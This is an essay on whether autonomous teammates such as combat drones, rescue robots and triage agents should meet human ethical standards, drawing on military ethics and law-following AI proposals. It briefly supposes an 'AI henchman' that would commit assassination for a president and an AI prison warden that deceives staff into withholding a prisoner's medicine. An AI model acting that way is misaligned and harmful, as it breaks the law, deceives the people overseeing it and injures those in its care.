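# Should autonomous teammates be held to the same ethical standards as human teammates?

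## What autonomous teammates are and what human teammates are held to

An autonomous teammate is a machine or program that has a role in a team and some freedom to choose its actions, and that the human members depend on. A standard example is an uncrewed aircraft that flies beside a piloted fighter and does some of what a second pilot used to do. Other possible examples are a robot that searches a collapsed building and a program that ranks casualties for treatment. The people who did this work before had obligations that came with the role. Soldiers may not shoot at civilians, nurses may not hide a mistake, and firefighters may not walk away from someone they have started to rescue. Whether those obligations should carry over to a machine in the same role is a practical question as well as a philosophical one, because somebody has to write the machine's specification.

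A human-autonomy team is a team of at least one person and one autonomous teammate working towards a shared goal. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) sets the same minimum. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) adds that the members must have distinct roles and depend on one another. These conditions exclude people who merely share a building with an autonomous machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner.

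### From tool to teammate

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish a tool from an autonomous teammate by comparing two machines to which a pilot might entrust his life. An autopilot does one rigid job that the pilot can easily check. He sets a heading and an altitude and treats it as part of the plane's controls. The pilot would probably recoil if his commander replaced his trusted wingman, the pilot who covers him in combat, with a drone. He would have to give up control and believe that the drone would protect him for the whole mission, with no simple way to check beforehand that it would.

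The example relies on a distinction between automation and autonomy. Automation does a narrow task under conditions that a designer or operator fixed in advance. It can still be sophisticated. An adaptive system, for example, might monitor a person's physiological signs and take over some of the work when they indicate overload. But a person set the threshold and the response, and the system has no authority to apply them elsewhere. An autonomous system has some authority to direct its own actions towards a goal, and it can cope, up to a point, with situations nobody designed it for. A plain tool is neither automated nor autonomous. The robots that searched the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001 were tools in this sense, because operators steered them by remote control.

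Autonomy alone does not make a machine a teammate. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a warehouse cart that plans its own work and steers around people but has no social relationship with them. People respond warmly to Paro, a robotic baby seal that serves as a companion, but it has no autonomy. Lyons and colleagues set five requirements for a real human-autonomy team. The machine must have a high level of agency, meaning the capability and authority to act. It must communicate, and its communication must let people understand its intent. The person and the machine must also share an understanding of the task and of who does what, and each must depend on the other's work.

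They also concede that the boundary between automation and autonomy is partly subjective, since machines run algorithms whichever label people use. When researchers asked workers about the "intelligent" technologies they used, only about a third regarded the technology as a teammate. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review, uses a stricter definition, reserving "teaming" for the most interdependent form of collaboration and requiring social bonding as well. Some critics reject the word "teammate" for machines altogether.

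How people perceive a machine seems a poor basis for deciding whether it counts as a teammate for ethical purposes. A pilot's fondness for a drone does not change what the drone may do to a civilian. Discretion (how much the machine decides without a person) and dependence (what happens to its teammates if it decides badly) are better criteria because an outsider can check both.

Designers can vary how much discretion an autonomous teammate has. *Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates* (Bhattacharyya and Carroll, 2022) describes an experiment by Rebensky and colleagues in which participants in a simulation searched for enemy targets with four drones in order to choose the safest route for a convoy. In the manual setting, the drones only helped to detect targets. In the advice setting, they also suggested whether a target was friend or enemy. In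 the consent setting, the drones classified the target and the participant had to confirm the classification. In the veto setting, the classification stood unless the participant objected. Performance, stress and workload looked better in the consent and veto settings, while trust in the drones did not differ significantly. So the same drone can be close to a tool or close to a teammate, depending on how it is configured.

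### What is in service and what is still on trial

In defence, the clearest current case is the U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet-powered, semi-autonomous aircraft that will fly with crewed fighters, extend their sensors and weapons, and take on risks that would otherwise fall to pilots. The Air Force calls this arrangement "human-machine teaming". In June 2026 it awarded its first production contracts, to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and to Anduril for the FQ-44A. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), the service was confident at the time that it would buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, with a long-term goal of roughly 1,000.

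Both types are still in testing. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter controlled an FQ-44A prototype from the air for simulated combat tasks. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the pilot gave high-level directives, which software on board the drone interpreted and executed in real time. This differs from a remotely piloted drone, which its operator flies. On 30 November Rogoway (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the General Atomics prototype had fired its first weapon, nearly six months after Anduril's did, and that the Air Force aims for 500 or more aircraft by 2032.

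The software is further behind than the airframes. Three companies are competing to supply it for this first batch, and Military Times reports that the Air Force plans to name a single primary supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force has therefore ordered the aircraft before settling on the software that will select their actions. It also owns an open software architecture that lets it move autonomy programs between aircraft, so it could later change how the same aircraft behave by switching suppliers.

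The evidence on emergency response is less firm, and much of it comes from simulation. A search robot would count as a teammate if it chose its own route through a damaged building and the crew dug where it reported signs of life. Lebiere and colleagues, whose work Bhattacharyya and Carroll also summarise, used data from a simulated search-and-rescue team to build a computational model of how people come to rely on a machine. They varied the cues that people saw, such as the number of sensors collecting data, and sometimes made the automation less reliable than the cues implied. Both changes could affect how much people relied on it. Lebiere and colleagues predicted that such cues could lead people to rely on a machine too much or too little, which is serious when the machine has reported that a room is empty.

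Medicine has many systems in daily use, but most of them do not meet the definition. Hospitals run software that monitors vital signs and test results and alerts staff when a patient may be getting worse. Nurses depend on these alerts, but they are still responsible for the treatment. Agents with more discretion are still experimental. In another of the studies that Bhattacharyya and Carroll summarise, Van der Waa and colleagues simulated triage, which is deciding the order in which to treat casualties when there are too few resources to treat everyone at once. They designed three ways of dividing the moral choices between a person and an agent, each giving the agent a different degree of autonomy.

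Research across the whole field also leans towards the laboratory. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams found mostly laboratory work of limited relevance to real settings. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experiments with human participants published between 2015 and 2025. They see a shift since 2020 towards applied and riskier settings, with defence, emergency response and healthcare well represented, but still ask for more studies that follow teams over time and in the places where they work. They did not grade the quality of the individual studies, so their count does not show how good the evidence is.

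### What the human members owe

Soldiers have the most explicit obligations. The rule of distinction forbids them to attack civilians, and the rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Distinction is often hard to apply. Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues (2023), in *From Military to Healthcare*, point out that combatants do not always look like combatants, and that some writers think a person must stay involved because telling combatants from civilians can require reading body language. Proportionality is hard to apply because no treaty specifies how many civilian deaths the destruction of a bridge would justify, so a commander has to make a judgement that other commanders would recognise as reasonable.

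A soldier must also refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a soldier who knowingly obeys such an order has no excuse. Military training otherwise teaches obedience, but this duty makes every soldier a check on his superiors. Some of the public want machines to provide a similar check. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey in which a majority thought autonomous robots should be able to refuse orders that violate some rules of engagement.

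Clinicians must treat people according to medical need, whatever their rank, wealth or nationality. In war this includes the enemy, since under the Geneva Conventions only urgent medical reasons justify treating one patient before another. In a mass-casualty event, however, a clinician may pass over a patient who has almost no chance of survival to reach one whom quick treatment would save. Clinicians must also seek consent. A patient who is able to decide must understand what the treatment involves and may refuse it, but in an emergency a clinician may generally treat an unconscious patient without consent. When something goes wrong, clinicians must report it to the institution and usually to the patient, even if the report will damage their own standing.

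Rescuers' obligations come more from training and service protocols than from treaties. Rescuers must not abandon a victim, especially one the crew has already reached and who has stopped looking for other help. They must also not add to the danger, for example by bringing down an unstable wall or becoming casualties themselves. These duties can conflict when a building is about to collapse with a living person inside. If the crew leader orders everyone out, the profession does not consider it abandonment as long as the danger was real and the crew had no safer way in.

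Some of these duties concern only outcomes, such as keeping a missile from hitting a school or a wall from falling on a victim. Others require certain abilities of the person who acts. Refusing an unlawful order requires seeing that it is unlawful, obtaining consent requires giving an explanation the patient can follow, and reporting one's own error requires noticing it. A machine might fulfill the duties about outcomes without having any equivalent of these abilities, so any argument about holding it to "the same ethical standard" should first separate the two kinds of duty.

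### Conduct, competence and answerability

Holding autonomous teammates to the same ethical standards as human teammates can mean judging their conduct by the same norms. A conduct standard is a norm for judging whether an action was right or wrong, regardless of who or what performed it. For example, "no attacks on civilians" can be a conduct standard for a rifleman, a drone or a minefield.

The phrase can also mean that the machine must have ethical competence, the abilities needed to recognise, weigh, follow and explain the norms that apply to its task. This is a stricter requirement than compliance alone. An engineer could program a drone never to release a weapon within a kilometre of a hospital on its map. The drone would then comply with part of the rule of distinction without recognising a hospital, but it would fail to protect a ward that a surgeon had set up in a school.

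Or the phrase can mean that the machine itself is answerable, so that it owes an explanation for the action and may face blame or punishment or have to repair the harm. All three meanings usually apply together to human professionals. An army trains a soldier to know the rules, judges the soldier's actions by them, and puts the soldier on trial for breaking them. With a machine, one meaning can apply without the others.

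In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, a U.S. Air Force release about a test of the Anduril prototype, a general states that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". In the same release, the Air Force promises that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon. The two statements are consistent if the person decides to fire and the aircraft carries out the steps.

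Suppose a pilot authorises a drone to shoot at a hostile aircraft inside a block of airspace, but the drone's software misidentifies an airliner that has strayed into the block as the target, and the missile kills everyone on board. The pilot's commander can call this a wrongful killing of civilians, under the same rule that protects airliners from human wingmen, and can ground every drone of that type until the makers have fixed the fault. He has then applied the conduct standard in full, even if he thinks it senseless to court-martial the drone. He would want an inquiry to question the pilot who set the limits, the officers who approved the drone and the engineers who built its software. It might find that none of them committed a crime, just as a human wingman who made an honest mistake might escape conviction, but the killing would still be a wrong that the rule exists to prevent. Whether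 the software could have told the two aircraft apart is a separate question of competence, and the answer would help decide which of those people had most to explain.

Oniani and colleagues similarly hold clinicians and developers answerable in healthcare. Van der Waa and colleagues argue that a person should be responsible for how an agent handles ethical principles. Rules on meaningful human control are based on the same idea. They require that people be able to understand, direct and answer for what a system does.

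There are three positions on what ethical standards, if any, an autonomous teammate should meet. The first is that it should meet the same standards as the person whose role it fills. The second is that ethical standards can bind only people, so the machine is equipment and every duty falls on those who design, approve, command and use it. The third is that the machine should meet standards of its own, stricter than the human ones in some respects or different in kind.

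## The case for the same standard

People can argue that a machine should meet the same standards as the person it replaces without believing that it has a conscience. They can base the argument on what is owed to the people it might harm, the duties of the job, the position of its human teammates, or how badly human soldiers sometimes behave.

### Victims' claims and the duties of a role

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship with a human crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Brian Michelson, a career US Army officer, uses the attack in a 2017 article for The Strategy Bridge. He imagines a commander who learns that an AI-enabled helicopter has killed and wounded dozens of civilians after several safeguards failed, and who regrets ever giving machines autonomy. Replace the helicopter with the gunship, Michelson points out, and this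 is roughly what happened at Kunduz. He is mainly interested in accountability, but the comparison also suggests an argument about victims:

1. A civilian has a claim against attack because she takes no part in the fighting, and a patient has a claim against surgery without consent because the body is his.
2. These facts stay the same whether a person or a machine fires the shot or makes the cut.
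3. So the machine's action has to meet the same norm as the person's.

The weak point in this argument is that a claim is always against somebody. If a rockslide had destroyed the hospital, the patients would still have died, but nobody would have wronged them, and a sceptic may think that a drone is more like a rockslide than like a gunner. But a military force sends the drone, so the patients have a claim against that force, which it cannot weaken by replacing a human crew with a machine. The same standard therefore still applies to the drone's conduct, though this leaves open whether the drone itself owes the patients anything.

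The premise that it doesn't matter who acts is also weaker in medicine than in war, because a patient who agrees to let one surgeon operate has not agreed to another surgeon, let alone a robot. But this exception doesn't support a laxer standard for machines, since it adds a requirement that the patient consent to the machine taking over.

The argument from roles is about the people who depend on the machine:

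1. Some duties belong to a job, whoever holds it. A wingman must warn his leader of an approaching missile.
2. Other people plan on the assumption that the holder of the job will perform them.
3. If a machine takes over the job without these duties, nobody performs them unless someone else takes them on.
4. So the machine should take over the duties with the job.

The premises also allow a commander to move the duties to another person, but that is often impossible in practice. A pilot whose wingman is now a drone cannot watch his own tail any better than before. Michelson argues that human fighters and "warbots", his word for offensive robots that can fire without immediate human intervention, both need some autonomy and must work under similar constraints. Commanders could set these limits as they already do for air-defence crews. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only when someone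 fires on it; under "weapons tight", only at a positively identified enemy; and under "weapons free", at anything it has not identified as friendly.

Jobs do change when machines take them over. When automatic lifts replaced lift attendants, nobody expected the lifts to greet passengers, but engineers did have to find a way to stop the doors closing on people's arms, which the attendants had previously prevented. Whether a duty carries over to the machine depends on what the duty was for. A triage program should therefore be held to the nurse's duty to ignore a casualty's rank, because that duty protects the other casualties, but not to her duty to wear the uniform properly.

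In remarks that the Modern War Institute published in 2017, Dan Maurer, a US Army lawyer, imagines Joe, a robot in an infantry squad that stands guard, treats wounds and tells dirty jokes, but cannot suffer. Maurer asks whether soldiers have duties to one another because of who the other is or because of what the other does. If duties depend on what the other does, the squad might have to risk lives to recover a damaged Joe, as it would for a wounded soldier. Maurer would rather see soldiers grow attached to a droid than lose their sympathy altogether, but most people will doubt that anyone should die for one. The argument from roles does not require anyone to. Joe has a duty to protect the squad because its members have lives to lose. Joe has no life to lose, so it can owe them protection without being owed the same in return.

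### Sharing in what the team does

A human member of the team may also have a complaint about a teammate with looser rules, because its wrongs may become partly his:

1. A person who knowingly contributes to a joint action shares responsibility for the wrongs in it.
2. The human members of a human-autonomy team contribute to what the machine does. They find targets for it, set its limits and rely on its cover.
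3. A machine under laxer norms would do things that its human teammates may not do.
4. So a laxer norm would make the human members share in wrongs that their own standards forbid.

In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, develops a related idea that he calls "moral enmeshment". He argues that people who fight alongside an autonomous weapon may feel responsible for what it does, especially if it breaks the laws of war, even though they did not decide to fire. He fears that some will suffer moral injury, which is lasting damage to the conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is deeply wrong.

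Alexander draws part of his case from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool act as one "collective", like a chimpanzee and the stick it uses to reach a banana. He also cites reports from bomb-disposal crews in Iraq and Afghanistan, who named their robots, held something like funerals for them and on rare occasions risked their lives to protect them. He borrows another example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that a bystander would not, and we would think less of him if he did not feel it.

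Alexander describes all this as a theoretical exploration. The nearest data come from the crews of remotely piloted drones. He cites one study that found no significant difference in the rate of mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, and others that found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. These findings suggest that distance does not protect people from psychological harm. They are weak evidence of how people would feel if a machine had decided to fire, because in drone crews a human makes that decision. Alexander also cites other writers who expect less moral injury once machines do the killing. Laboratory experiments on trust measure people's reactions to a machine's misconduct more directly.

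Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible. Williams's driver is innocent, so a pilot who merely felt as he does would have done nothing wrong either. But suppose an air force let its drones accept far more civilian deaths for the same target than its pilots may accept, and a pilot led such a drone to a target. He could not call the extra deaths bad luck, because he knew about the drone's laxer limit before he took off. He would be more like a man who lends his lorry to a driver he knows is drunk. The argument from complicity is therefore good when the human members of a team know the machine's norms and have some choice about working with it. It is much weaker for a nurse whose hospital installed a triage program without telling her how it ranks people.

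### Soldiers as they are

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, starts from how soldiers actually behave. One can set out his reasoning, as it bears on standards, like this:

1. Soldiers sometimes break the rules of war because they are afraid, angry or exhausted.
2. Designers can build a machine that has no fear for itself and no wish for revenge, so it can hold its fire where a soldier would shoot first.
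3. Such a machine could keep the rules at least as well as soldiers do.
4. So there is no reason to hold it to laxer rules.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues cautiously that autonomous systems will "potentially be capable of performing more ethically" than soldiers, and that even imperfect ones could reduce civilian casualties. In an essay for The World (2013), he says he assumes that war is inevitable and that armies will eventually use autonomous systems in it. He adds that combat now often moves too fast for people to make fully informed and rational decisions about lethal force. He designed the "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks. The US Army Research Office funded part of this work. In a later essay, Arkin notes that by "autonomy" he does not mean free will.

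Arkin's argument supports a shared standard in another way, because saying that a machine behaves more ethically than a soldier requires judging both by the same rules.

For evidence of how humans behave, he relies on a US Army report, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in August and September 2006, interviewed commanders and held focus groups, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Harben (2007) explains in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that commanders in Iraq had asked for an examination of ethical behaviour, the first by such a team, to improve training.

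Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines surveyed agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. Human Rights First noted that 17% in each service would have treated all non-combatants as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* adds that 41% of soldiers and 44% of marines would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life, although the Army's field manual prohibited any physical contact during questioning. Reuters' *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007) reported that just 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent Iraqi. Of those surveyed, 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily.

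Most of these figures are about attitudes, and a marine who endorses torture in a survey may never harm a prisoner. The Army's acting Surgeon General said at the time that the troops were not acting on such thoughts, but the 10% were describing things they had done. That figure combines damage to property with mistreatment of people, so HuffPost overstated this when it reported that 10% had personally abused civilians. The true share could be higher or lower, because people have reasons to hide a crime even in an anonymous questionnaire, and a few may boast. The Pentagon had also chosen the units with the most exposure to combat, so the results do not describe the Army as a whole.

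The self-reports show that a substantial minority of people in hard-fighting units rejected some of the rules, and that some admitted to breaking them. That is enough to support Arkin's premise about soldiers. The survey didn't count unlawful killings or compare soldiers with machines, so it cannot support his premise about machines. It gives some support to his explanation, since soldiers on long and repeated tours were angrier and more likely to lash out at civilians. But that also suggests a cheaper remedy, sending soldiers home sooner. Anger is also only one cause of civilian deaths, and a machine without emotions could still misidentify a hospital.

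Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, accepts in *Robots and respect* (2016) that there is some ethical case for letting machines select targets in specific settings. It seems right to treat Arkin's claim as a hypothesis that may hold for some tasks, such as shooting down incoming missiles at sea, well before it holds for a crowded street.

### Law-following AI

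The most detailed proposal for applying human standards to machines comes from legal scholars. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes work, especially in government, should rigorously obey a broad set of the laws that would bind a human in the same position. The agents should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse illegal instructions. In an earlier sketch, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe assumed that laws would apply to such a system "in the same way that they would to a human".

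O'Keefe and colleagues limit their proposal to agents that work through computers and set robotics aside as a separate field. The proposal would still cover an agent that operated a military drone by remote link. In their main military example, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military cyber agents to assassinate her opponent. Human officers would have a duty to refuse and might fear prosecution if they obeyed. A merely loyal agent, which O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", would have no such fear and would break the law whenever this served the president and she was likely enough to get away with it.

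O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law treat the agent as a "legal actor", meaning that it would recognise the agent as capable of actions of its own and impose duties on it. A legal person, such as a citizen or a company, has both rights and duties, but it is possible to have one without the other. The law already protects small children while demanding little of them. Under the proposal, AI agents would be in the reverse position, with duties but not necessarily rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and they reject it as a model because enslaved people had interests that the law wrongly ignored. They leave open whether AI systems might have interests of their own.

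They base the duty on what the agent can do. We blame the stabber for a stabbing, not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, they argue, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. An AI agent is like that knife if it can read a law, reason about it and change its behaviour accordingly.

Many laws also refer to a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, and people disagree about whether machines have mental states. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could infer an agent's intent from its instructions and behaviour, as courts do with people, or look at the reasoning the agent wrote down before it acted. They also suggest that the law could drop the mental element. An agent would then commit the offence if it performed the forbidden act where a reasonable person, with the same information and cognitive capabilities,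 would have expected the harm.

O'Keefe and colleagues give another example of why they think duties on people are not enough. A prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. Under US law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. The relevant statute allows suits only against a "person", the state may have immunity, and the agent deceived the staff who withheld the medicine, so the prisoner has nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that only demonstrably law-following agents should hold such posts. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) likewise want a government to verify an agent's obedience before giving it power.

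This would make the injury less likely, but it would not restore the lawsuit. If a supposedly law-following warden broke the law, the prisoner would be in the same position as before unless legislators also changed the liability rules. The proposal therefore applies human conduct standards to the machine and requires some of the competence needed to meet them, but it leaves people to settle much of the question of who answers for failures. O'Keefe and colleagues say that the machine's duties should not relieve its developers and users of theirs.

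Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that existing law already contains actors without full personhood, so the legal category is less unusual than it sounds. She is more doubtful about the engineering. After a workshop with more than forty scholars, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), who support law-following AI, still call it only "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

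The law also covers only part of what human teammates have to do, and it covers less for rescuers than for soldiers. A search robot might break no law by leaving a trapped man as soon as its battery ran low.

### Duties that a machine cannot fulfil

One objection is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If a drone's sensors cannot detect that a soldier has raised his hands to surrender, it seems pointless to say the drone has a duty to spare him. Many of human teammates' duties require abilities that a machine may lack, so the objection threatens much of the case for holding both to the same standard.

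A person or machine that cannot meet a job's ethical standard should not be given the job. An army keeps a recruit who cannot tell friend from foe away from the shooting until he has learned, rather than giving him a special rule that lets him shoot anyone. Likewise, if the drone cannot reliably detect surrender, the army should keep it away from places where people might surrender.

The weakness of this reply is that it relies on the commander's duty not to send the drone, which brings it close to the view that ethical standards bind only people. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting the objection's principle and giving duties only to agents that can reason about the law. But if ability were the only source of duties, a manufacturer could avoid them by leaving abilities out, and a cruder weapon would have fewer obligations than a sophisticated one. That cannot be right from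 the civilian's point of view. O'Keefe and colleagues also require developers and users to make sure their agents follow the law, which closes most of this loophole.

Refusing an unlawful order is a special case because Maurer's Joe cannot disobey his programming, which presumably means that he follows the commands of people with the right rank. The law requires every private to refuse such an order, but Joe, as described, could not. Designers could program him to refuse, and the prisoners he was ordered to shoot would then be as safe as if a soldier had refused. Whether Joe would deserve credit depends on whether a machine can be a moral agent, but the prisoners' safety does not.

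### Which human?

The Army survey is also evidence against the position Arkin uses it to support. A machine that only has to behave as well as soldiers do is held to a poor standard, since one in ten soldiers admits to mistreating civilians or their property. "The same standard as a human" can mean three things.

A machine can be compared with the average human by measuring how people in the role actually behave and checking whether the machine does better. It can also be compared with a competent professional, the standard courts and inquiries use when they ask what a properly trained person would have done with the information available. Or it can be held to a written rule, such as the ban on attacking civilians, regardless of how many people break it.

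In an invented example, checkpoint guards wrongly shoot at an average of 4 of every 10,000 civilian cars, guards who follow their training at 1, and a machine at 2. The machine does better than the average guard but worse than one who follows the training. Under the written norm, the machine should not have fired at either car, and somebody has to find out why it did.

Each comparator is useful for a different decision. A commander who has to choose tonight between the machine and his tired guards should compare the machine with the human average, and Arkin is right that an imperfect machine may be the better choice. But the average is a bad standard for the machine's designers. It depends on who is sampled, and any machine will look better when compared with units picked for heavy combat. The average can also change. The commanders who asked for the survey wanted to train their troops better,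 and if they succeeded, a machine that had matched the old average would fall below the new one.

Designers should therefore build systems to meet the written norm, because that is what an army teaches its soldiers, whatever they later say in surveys. But even careful people make honest mistakes, and the norm does not settle how to treat them. To judge those mistakes, an inquiry needs to compare the agent with a competent professional. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a version of this comparison, a reasonable-person test that credits the reasonable person with the agent's own information and capabilities. Under this test, a drone that can see a stethoscope from three kilometres away would be at fault for mistakes that would be excusable in a pilot, a result that supporters of a single standard may not expect.

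## The case for holding only people to ethical standards

Some think that ethical standards apply only to people. In their view, a machine has only a specification, which lists what it must do and how reliably. If a drone fails to meet its specification, its owners can return it to the manufacturer, but it makes no sense to call the drone "at fault" or to say that it should have known better, however good its sensors are.

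The reasoning usually runs like this:

1. An ethical standard tells someone what he ought to do, so it can bind only a moral agent, a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for doing so.
2. No existing machine is a moral agent.
3. So ethical standards bind people and not machines.

Many supporters of a shared standard reject the first premise but accept the second, at least for the weapons now being tested. The second premise still matters because philosophers disagree about what machines lack, and the answer affects which kinds of standard machines are exempt from.

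### What machines are said to lack

Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that a moral agent must be able to deliberate, foresee the likely results of its actions, assess its reasons and act on that assessment. She doesn't require consciousness or emotion. In her view, current machines aren't moral agents because they lack "reflexive autonomy", which would require them to evaluate the code that guides them and change it for reasons of their own. Until they can do this, the plans they carry out belong to their engineers, programmers and operators.

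One of Erskine's examples is the Phalanx, a naval defence system that can find, track and shoot at a target, then check whether the target is destroyed, without human help. The Phalanx only reacts and cannot come to doubt that it should be shooting, although people call it autonomous. Erskine also separates autonomy from freedom. A soldier ordered at gunpoint to shoot a civilian is still a moral agent, though we might excuse her because she was not free. Excuses don't apply to the Phalanx, because nobody could blame it.

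In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) similarly distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy. A weapon acts autonomously if nobody oversees its decisions as it makes them. To have autonomy, it would also have to be able to question every rule it was given, including the most basic. Bellaby considers two ways of programming ethics into a weapon. Programmers could write all the rules in advance, but they would have to foresee every situation and the right response to it. Or they could give the weapon examples to extrapolate from, but its guesses would get worse the less a situation resembled the examples. He thinks neither method produces autonomy, because people still set the limits within which the weapon works.

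Bellaby argues that a soldier can always refuse an order, and that we expect him to refuse an unjustified one. This is a reply to the objection that soldiers follow orders too, and that armies work hard to make obedience automatic. Military conditioning may make refusal difficult, but it is not built into "the very fabric" of a soldier as code is built into a machine.

The contrast between people and machines is less sharp than Bellaby suggests. Nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that shape his conscience, and few people ever revise their most basic moral assumptions. If autonomy required such revision, many soldiers would lack it. Erskine sets a lower threshold, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who points out that we treat people as moral agents even though their rationality and independence are limited. Still, soldiers can question their orders, even if they rarely do, whereas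 a drone has no means of doing so.

Bellaby also thinks it would be a mistake to build a fully autonomous weapon. A weapon that could reject any of its rules could reject the rule against attacking civilians, so no commander could rely on it. Erskine makes a similar point against people who hope for lethal machines that are fully autonomous yet certain to respect the ethics of war. Armies therefore have good reason never to buy a machine that meets the condition for moral agency. If no ethical standard of any kind could apply to a machine until it met that condition, weapons would stay exempt as long as their makers avoided full autonomy.

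In a 2015 paper, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that even if a machine always did what a good soldier would do, it would not do it for the right reasons, because a machine cannot act for reasons at all. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who kills only legitimate targets but gives no weight to the harm he does them. It seems wrong to send him if the army could instead send a soldier who takes killing seriously. They think the same objection applies to sending the machine, although other considerations could outweigh it.

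But an army would still hold the sociopath to the rules of distinction and proportionality, and put him on trial for breaking them. His motives don't exempt him from conduct standards, so the machine's lack of motives shouldn't exempt it either. If ethical competence includes caring about victims, the argument does defeat the claim that a machine has it. But if competence only means recognising, weighing, following and explaining norms, the sociopath may be very competent.

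Erskine and Bellaby have a stronger case against answerability, because a machine that could not have questioned its rules does not deserve blame for following them. Their arguments also give reason to doubt that a machine would act competently in situations its rules don't cover. But neither argument rules out conduct standards. Bellaby accepts that an autonomous machine may carry out ethically justified actions, and calling an action justified means judging it by a norm.

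### Organisations, children and agents without minds

We blame states for wars of aggression and fine oil companies for spills, although neither states nor companies have feelings. This is a problem for the view that machines cannot be moral agents because they have no inner life. Erskine considers most states, transnational companies and non-governmental organisations to be moral agents in their own right, because each has an identity beyond that of its members, a procedure for making decisions and reviewing its reasons, a way to carry out its decisions, continuity over time, and a conception of itself as a unit. A "coalition of the willing" has no such decision-making procedure, so its member states are responsible for what it does.

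This is a good reply to anyone who thinks answerability requires a mind like ours, but it supports holding machines answerable less than it might seem to. An oil company can review the policy that led to a spill and adopt a better one, which is the kind of reflection Erskine says machines lack. It can also compensate the victims, and its managers and shareholders will feel the loss. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (Greenberg and Marble, 2023) points out that autonomous systems have nothing to lose or gain and that punishment does not deter them. It concludes that judgement should stay with people, who are vulnerable and feel responsible to others.

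The point about punishment is convincing, since a fine would mean nothing to a drone. The conclusion about judgement is more doubtful. An air traffic controller's mistakes don't put him in physical danger, yet passengers trust him because of his training and record. They may also be glad that he would feel terrible about a crash, but that is not the main thing that prevents one.

In a 2004 paper on the morality of artificial agents, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an agent as a system that interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. In their account, whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. They consider an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind, intentions or feelings. They separate accountability,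 by which they mean being the source of a good or evil action, from responsibility, which involves deserving praise or blame. People can correct a harmful artificial agent by modifying, isolating or deleting it without thinking that it deserves this.

This definition makes it very easy to count as a moral agent. A spam filter that learns from experience and deletes an email about someone's biopsy results might qualify, though most people would find it odd to call it a moral agent. But Floridi and Sanders are right that we can correct an agent without blaming it. Their argument supports standards of conduct for machines, but leaves only people answerable in the ordinary sense.

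A four-year-old who bites another child is not responsible in the way an adult would be, but her parents still tell her that biting is wrong, pull her away and apologise to the other family. Erskine says that we don't regard the very young as bearers of duties, which is clearly true of babies. But adults judge a child's conduct by norms for years before she is fully responsible, and her parents answer for much of it. If people can apply a conduct standard to a child without holding her fully answerable, they can do the same with a machine.

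Unlike a drone, a child can become a responsible adult, and parents correct her partly to help her become one. But they would stop her from biting another child even if they knew she would never learn, because biting hurts the other child.

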